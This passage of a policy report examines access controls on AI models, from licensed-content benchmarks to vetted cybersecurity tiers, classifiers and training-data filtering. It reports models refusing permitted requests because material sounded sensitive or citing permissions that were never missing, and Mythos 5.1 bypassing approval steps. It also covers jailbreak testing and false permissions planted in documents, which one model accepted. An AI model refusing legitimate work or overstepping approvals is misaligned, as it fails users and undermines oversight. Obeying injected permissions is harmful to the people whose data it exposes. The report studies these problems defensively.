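
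*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tests AI agents that choose which assets to use in a task. It covers 11 models released by December 2025 and gives the same tasks to people without legal training. That comparison is worth copying, because if most people also choose the wrong asset, the rule may be unclear.

### Benchmarks for role-based access

A combined score such as F1 can hide whether a system allows forbidden requests, which would worry rightsholders, or refuses permitted ones, which would worry users. In Klisura and colleagues' database tests, Llama 3.1 8B had F1 scores of 0.71 on Spider and 0.63 on BIRD when it decided in a single step. On Spider it caught only 58% of forbidden requests, but 94% of its refusals were correct. On BIRD it caught 83%, but about half of its refusals were mistakes.

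Some requests call for a partial answer. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an intern and an executive who ask the same question about company records and should get different amounts of detail. An answer counts as appropriate only if it is correct and leaks nothing, including by paraphrase or approximation. With the rules in its prompt, Qwen2.5 14B leaked in 47% of cases and answered appropriately in 49%. A version fine-tuned on examples and also given the rules leaked in 34% of cases, but only 17% of its answers were appropriate because so many were wrong. The paper's own method, which rewards the model for giving the right level of detail, leaked in 6% of cases and answered appropriately in 90%.

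Those results come from invented records, and another language model did the scoring, although the researchers checked its scores against human judgements. Each role in the test can also see everything the role below it can see, whereas in the invented company, lawyers and marketing staff see different things and neither group is above the other.

SudoBench has the most recent results, for ten models from spring 2026. The models passed 5.8% of the pairs when they had no information about who wrote a document or what the user could do, and 49% when they had both. Adding a perfect check that blocked every unauthorised action raised this only to 63%, because a check can't make a model complete a request it has declined. In every condition, the models failed 37% to 39% of the permitted requests. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures and found that in 22% the model refused because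 the material sounded sensitive, and in 12% it cited a missing permission that the system had not reported. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of the permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the permitted requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones.

The wording of a permission also affects what a model discloses. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), models with no rule about personal details disclosed them in 38% of tasks where they were irrelevant. When the prompt allowed specific details "where relevant", they did so in 75%. An assistant told that a user may see the contracts might therefore mention a contract's penalty unprompted while helping her write an email to the other party. The test needs to include requests from users who are entitled to see the restricted material, but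 where that material is irrelevant to the task.

### What the test leaves out

Testers cannot anticipate every request. A user might ask for an article as a list of crossword clues, or one word per line. Logs of real requests can reveal such tricks, but reading a random sample would be slow because, in the example above, about one answer in 20,000 is a leak. Reviewers should concentrate on outputs that scored just below a filter's threshold, and on accounts with many refusals followed by a success. When they find a leak, the deployer should add the request that caused it, and several variations, to the test.

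Wrongful blocks are much easier to find, since about nine in ten blocked requests are wrongly blocked. Appeals help, but many users will give up without appealing, so reviewers should also check a random sample of blocks. Even if only 2% of wrongly blocked users appealed, there would be about 2,000 cases a day, which would take 167 hours to review at five minutes each.

Testing single answers also misses what users can piece together from several, such as an article collected in 50-word quotations. The deployer should test whole conversations and groups of accounts, and score the combined output of each. It can also search its logs by article to see how much of each one users have received.

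A test result applies only to the version tested, so the deployer should repeat the test after every change to the model, the system prompt, a filter's threshold or the document index. Replacing the model can undo a control even if the code stays the same. When Siu and colleagues put false permissions or author labels inside documents, six of the ten models never acted on them, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions. Small changes in a score may be noise, since a single run of their benchmark differed from the average of five by 3 points. If the deployer uses the same requests each time, it can see which answers changed.

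The people who built a system are likely to overlook the same things when testing it as they did when building it, which is the main reason to pay for an outside audit. VN.ai's audit used only prompts and starting images, but an auditor working for the deployer can also have test accounts in every role, access to the logs, and the ability to switch layers off. The auditor should keep some requests secret so that the deployer can't tune the filters to them, and should publish the number of attempts, the budget and the error rate of whatever judged the answers. The judge's error rate matters because leaks are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean answers and the true leakage rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 requests will produce about 30 false alarms and 3 real leaks.

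### What a rightsholder can check from outside

The publisher can run a small version of the audit by asking for the same 100 articles from two ordinary accounts, one with a subscription and one without, and comparing the answers. It repeats the test on 1 January 2028, when neither account should get a quotation. Including articles from the past week helps to locate a leak, because the base model can't have memorised them and any copied text must have come through retrieval. The publisher could also slightly change the wording in the copies it supplies under the licence. If that wording reached a non-subscriber, it would point to the licensed copy as the source rather than one of the 40 regional papers.

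The studio can test enforcement by describing its character to the model without naming it, from both a consumer account and a business account. The company is in the best position to test, because it controls its employees' accounts and can check its whole column of the matrix.

A leak found this way is strong evidence that the enforcement fails, but finding none is only weak evidence that it holds. Even *Extracting books from production language models* makes no general claim about how much commercial services leak. A rightsholder will probably hit usage limits long before 3,000 attempts, and a deployer that recognised the test accounts could treat them more strictly. The licence should therefore allow automated testing from accounts that the rightsholder doesn't have to disclose.

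The publisher cannot confirm by querying the system that the deployer has deleted a module, rebuilt its index or purged its saved copies. If the archive stops appearing in answers, the deployer may have deleted it or only added a filter. The publisher also cannot see what other users receive. It depends on the contract for this information, so the contract should give an independent auditor access to the servers, require notice before a model change, and entitle the publisher to the test results for its own material.

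## Applying the same controls to dangerous capabilities

The hypothetical assistant's controls determine who may see an article, a cartoon character or a contract. AI companies now use similar controls to restrict who may use certain model capabilities. A model that can find and exploit software flaws, for example, can help both an engineer repairing them and a criminal trying to break in. Security specialists call such capabilities dual-use, and much of advanced biology is dual-use too.

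### The case for checking who is asking

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, discusses requests whose danger depends on who makes them. A question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. A filter that checks only the wording has to answer both or refuse both. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a plainly harmful question into several ordinary ones.

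Wybitul proposes refusing these grey-zone requests by default and letting users unlock categories of knowledge by proving their identity or qualifications. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, gene-editing protocols would require an identity check costing under $2 per user, and the antibody question would require a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies an answer's category, and the server checks it against the user's credentials. The assistant handles a subscriber's request for a quotation in much the same way.

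Wybitul argues that no legitimate user is worse off if a provider asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused. This holds only if the provider doesn't start asking for proof on requests it used to answer. Once a verification scheme exists, the provider loses less by refusing unverified users, so it may be tempted to require verification for more topics.

To stop people from splitting a dangerous request into smaller questions, models would have to ask for verification before answering some questions they now answer freely, which would inconvenience users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But most people never ask about pathogens, so nearly all of the inconvenience would fall on a small group of biologists.

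Wybitul also suggests storing each restricted subject in its own module and checking the user's credentials whenever the module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. The idea was only theoretical in 2025, but GRAM has since separated subjects into modules in models of up to 5 billion weights.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, but Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted customers. The underlying model is the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The versions differ in their safeguards, which interrupt far more security and biology work in Fable.

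Security teams get access through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) divides it into three tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team attacks an organisation's systems with its permission, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
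|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also a record of security testing, such as an accreditation | Also authority to test such systems; review with the US government |
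| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers only the organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the model for its clients must apply separately. Only one type of client service is now open in all tiers. Clients of that service receive finished reports but cannot prompt the model or see its raw output.

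Software can easily enforce several of these rules. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of approved users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Purpose is as hard to check here as it was for the studio's "personal images". Applicants for the Red Team tier confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but the model can't verify that approval from a list of network addresses.

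The tier also requires controls on outgoing network traffic, which could make part of this promise checkable. The customer could prove that it controls certain systems, and its network could then block the model's tools from reaching any others.

### OpenAI's separate model

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further on security tasks and to refuse less often. The company measured how often each model carried out requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack.

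| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test must come from its own training. The test measures willingness more than skill, and Sol has plenty of skill. When OpenAI asked both models to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack, Sol did better than the specialised model under the standard limit of 300 turns.

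The public version of Sol therefore seems to have much of the restricted ability but withhold it. The experiments with password-locked models and OpenAI's own training of the Cyber model both suggest that a little further training could bring such an ability out. The restriction works only as long as nobody outside OpenAI can train Sol freely or obtain its weights.

OpenAI has since added finer divisions. Its current help page says that OpenAI relaxes refusals in its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red customers, and that the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval even within Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must have a physical security key. Reduced refusals are also off by default, which is sensible because an approved engineer doesn't need them for routine work such as writing a spreadsheet formula.

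### What the classifiers stop, and what they cost

Outside these programmes, Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers. When one of them flagged a request to Fable 5, the first public model of this class, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post by the file-storage company Box, cites Anthropic's launch results, in which Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts on a test involving flaws in the Firefox browser and Fable 5 succeeded in none.

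That test shows what happens when nobody tries to evade the classifiers. Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them and found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, according to SecurityWeek. If testers find such methods at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours still allows, at 95% confidence, a rate as high as one per 333 hours, which is less than a week's work for ten people working full time.

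Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that outside testers likewise found no critical jailbreak in the next version. Shortly before releasing Fable 5, however, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release of such abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

Anthropic's researchers have published more exact figures for controls on chemical and biological weapons content. Their Constitutional Classifiers learn from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The original 2025 version added 23.7% to the computation needed for each answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a design in which a classifier that uses little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive one. This design used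 a fortieth of the computation needed to run the second classifier on everything.

The newer system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with roughly 0.5% for the original, according to Wybitul. On 10 million requests a day, that is 5,000 refusals instead of about 50,000. Nearly all of these refusals are probably mistakes, since so few users want a weapon. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the newer system, and no attack got answers to all eight forbidden questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. An attack that got good answers to three of the eight would not have counted as a success, so this standard is weaker than it sounds.

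Biologists have had more trouble with wrongful blocking than these averages suggest. Anthropic says its updated classifier for Fable fires 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. According to Forkast, questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to the less capable Opus 5 after that update, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. In cybersecurity, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1, partly because it decided to let the public search for flaws but not write exploits, rather than entirely because of a better classifier.

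The loss of ability can also be measured, because Fable and Mythos share a model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is designed to measure coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The five-point gap is therefore roughly what legitimate programmers lose when the safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research, the gap between the 5.2 versions was 0.7 points.

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is still better for the user than refusing it. A student whose biology question triggers the classifier gets a good answer from Opus and may not mind the switch. The invented assistant does the equivalent when it produces a generic cartoon animal.

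### When anyone can have the weights

These classifiers and tiers do not apply to a model that people run on their own machines, and brief further training can undo a trained refusal. The developer's remaining option is to leave the dangerous material out of the first training run. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

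The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. By comparison, Che and colleagues undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. This is the strongest evidence that a developer can release a model's weights without releasing knowledge of a particular subject.

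However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, so someone who already has the right documents can get help understanding them. The filter increases how much an attacker must find elsewhere, and its benefit depends on how hard the documents are to find.

Filtering training data is likely to work better for facts than for skills. A developer can remove papers about a particular pathogen and keep the rest of biology. But exploiting software draws on an understanding of how programs work, which the model learns from ordinary code, and no developer will filter ordinary code out of a coding assistant's training data.

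Open models from other developers also limit what access tiers can achieve. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, notes that open models such as DeepSeek's have sometimes been highly competitive with the best closed ones. It suggests that future schemes may need the companies that host open models to take part. An attacker with enough computers could still run an open model without those companies.

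For cybersecurity, then, a tier mostly gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with a strong model before attackers have one as good. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first programme of this kind, gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Finding a flaw protects people only once somebody repairs it and users install the repair, and the count doesn't show how often that has happened.

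### Stolen logins and approved users

An access programme gives attackers a reason to steal its users' logins. Suppose each approved account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. An organisation with 25 approved users then has about a 2.5% chance of losing at least one account that year, and an organisation with 75 users has about a 7% chance. A programme with 10,000 users would average ten thefts a year. Ten stolen subscriber accounts would let ten people read the publisher's archive without paying, but one stolen Red Team account could be enough for a serious attack.

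Both companies have responded with stricter logins. Anthropic requires customers to replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will stop accepting ordinary API keys and will require login methods that resist phishing. These measures do little to stop users from lending out their accounts.

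Approved users can also misuse the model. A tester could attack a company that never agreed to a test. Background checks on staff can help prevent this, and both companies monitor use. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A named employer also risks its reputation if its staff misuse the model. Monitoring an account over time can reveal a harmful project that a user has split into harmless-looking questions, which a filter reading one message at a time would miss.

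Keeping such records creates a risk of surveillance, as Wybitul acknowledges, because the provider can link a person's identity to everything they asked. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. That protects confidential work and would help a company catch a rogue employee. The safeguard is much weaker if the organisation itself is the problem, since it would then be reviewing alerts about its own conduct.

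A model can cause harm even when the user is honest if it goes further than the user asked. OpenAI's announcement lists misalignment beside misuse as a risk of running models with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes bypassed approval steps. A credential establishes that the user may test a system but can't keep the model within that system, so OpenAI advises customers to run the model in an isolated environment and specify which systems it may access.

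### Who gets left out

Legitimate researchers can fail a vetting process for reasons unrelated to risk. A freelance researcher may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but neither Red Team Access nor Daybreak Red accepts applications from individuals. Wybitul warns that requiring certificates that exist only in some countries would exclude qualified people elsewhere, and suggests approving them manually in the meantime. Anthropic lets small testing firms without an accreditation apply instead with two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a recent piece of client work.

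Other exclusions are deliberate. An earlier October version of the help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Those are reasonable concerns, but an applicant can't resolve them by improving its security.

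Biology programmes are narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers. Anthropic enrolled the first members of its biology programme in partnership with the US government. A small university laboratory is probably less able to meet such conditions than a large drug company, even if its work is just as safe.

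### June 2026

A publisher can decide who uses its archive because it owns the archive, but nobody owns the ability to find software flaws, so someone has to claim the authority to decide who may use it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to choose which defenders get the best tools. The US government made its own choice three days after the article appeared.

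Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

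The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad (Fortune, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A service can estimate which country a user is in from the connection, but not the user's nationality, which few commercial services had any reason to record. The system therefore had at best the data to restrict access by location, but the order required restricting it by nationality.

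Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports the company's statement that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI did not name the customers, so outsiders could not judge whether they had been chosen fairly. The process was nominally voluntary, under an executive order Trump had signed earlier that month.

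The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed Amazon's analysis of the problem, said other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed every risk he found. If he was right, the restriction kept defenders from using the model for 18 days and did little to hinder attackers.

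Despite this episode, governments still have a reason to be involved in these decisions, because a developer earns money from every customer it approves and so has an interest in judging its own safeguards sufficient. But the government didn't publish an acceptable leakage rate or a test that Fable had failed. A publisher and a deployer can set both in advance in their contract, and a regulator could do so in its rules.

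### A leaked lyric and a leaked weapon method

Copyright enforcement and capability enforcement share most of their machinery, but they differ in what they have to achieve.

| | Licensed text or character | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The rightsholder | The developer, sometimes a government |
| What the limit covers | Works that somebody can list | A skill that shades into ordinary knowledge |
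| The same content in other words | Often allowed | As harmful as the original |
| Copies available elsewhere | No excuse for infringement | May make blocking pointless |
| After a leak | Payment, correction or a court order | Perhaps no remedy |
| What matters in a test | How often material leaks | Whether anyone succeeds at all |

The copy filter is the control that most clearly fails for dangerous capabilities, because a summary of a dangerous method still conveys the method. In this respect, dangerous information is more like the company's contracts than a newspaper article. A deployer can keep a document describing a dangerous method away from the model, as it does with the contracts, but it can't withhold a skill that the base model learned from large amounts of ordinary code.

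Even experts have trouble deciding where a dangerous capability begins. The studio's staff can look at a picture and mark whether it shows their character, but security work is harder to divide. Anthropic decided to let Fable search for flaws but not exploit them, although a security engineer often has to exploit a flaw to find out whether it is serious. Wherever the company puts the line, it will block some defenders and help some attackers.

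Public availability makes an output less dangerous but does not excuse copyright infringement. An assistant that recites the publisher's strike report infringes even if 40 regional papers also ran it. An assistant that explains something from a standard textbook adds little danger, so a capability test should compare what a user achieves with the model against what the same person achieves with a search engine and other public models. Stamos made this kind of objection to the June order.

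The largest difference is how much failure people can accept. In the earlier example, controls that caught 95% of out-of-scope requests let through 500 a day. If each of those produced a newspaper article, and the contract priced articles at €0.50 each, the deployer would owe the publisher €91,250 a year. Both might prefer that to a stricter filter that annoyed subscribers. Courts may also accept imperfect controls. Szpunar's proposed test for Google's chatbot required credible and effective measures, not perfect ones.

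If one request in 10 million came from somebody who wanted to build a weapon and could do it with the right answer, the same traffic would include one such request a day. Controls that leaked on only 0.1% of these requests would fail about once every three years, and no payment could undo the harm. To keep the chance of any failure in ten years below 1%, the leakage rate would have to be under about 3 in a million. Testers would need roughly 1.1 million independent attempts without a leak to confirm that with 95% confidence, whereas 3,000 was already a large test for one cell of the licence matrix.

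These requests are invented. Real ones are not independent, because a determined person tries repeatedly, and that makes the target harder to reach. No classifier's published test comes close to confirming such a rate, so the developer of a model with this kind of knowledge can't rely on the classifier alone. It also has to keep as much of that knowledge as it can out of the publicly served weights, monitor accounts over weeks instead of judging only single messages, and rely on barriers outside the model, such as controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment.
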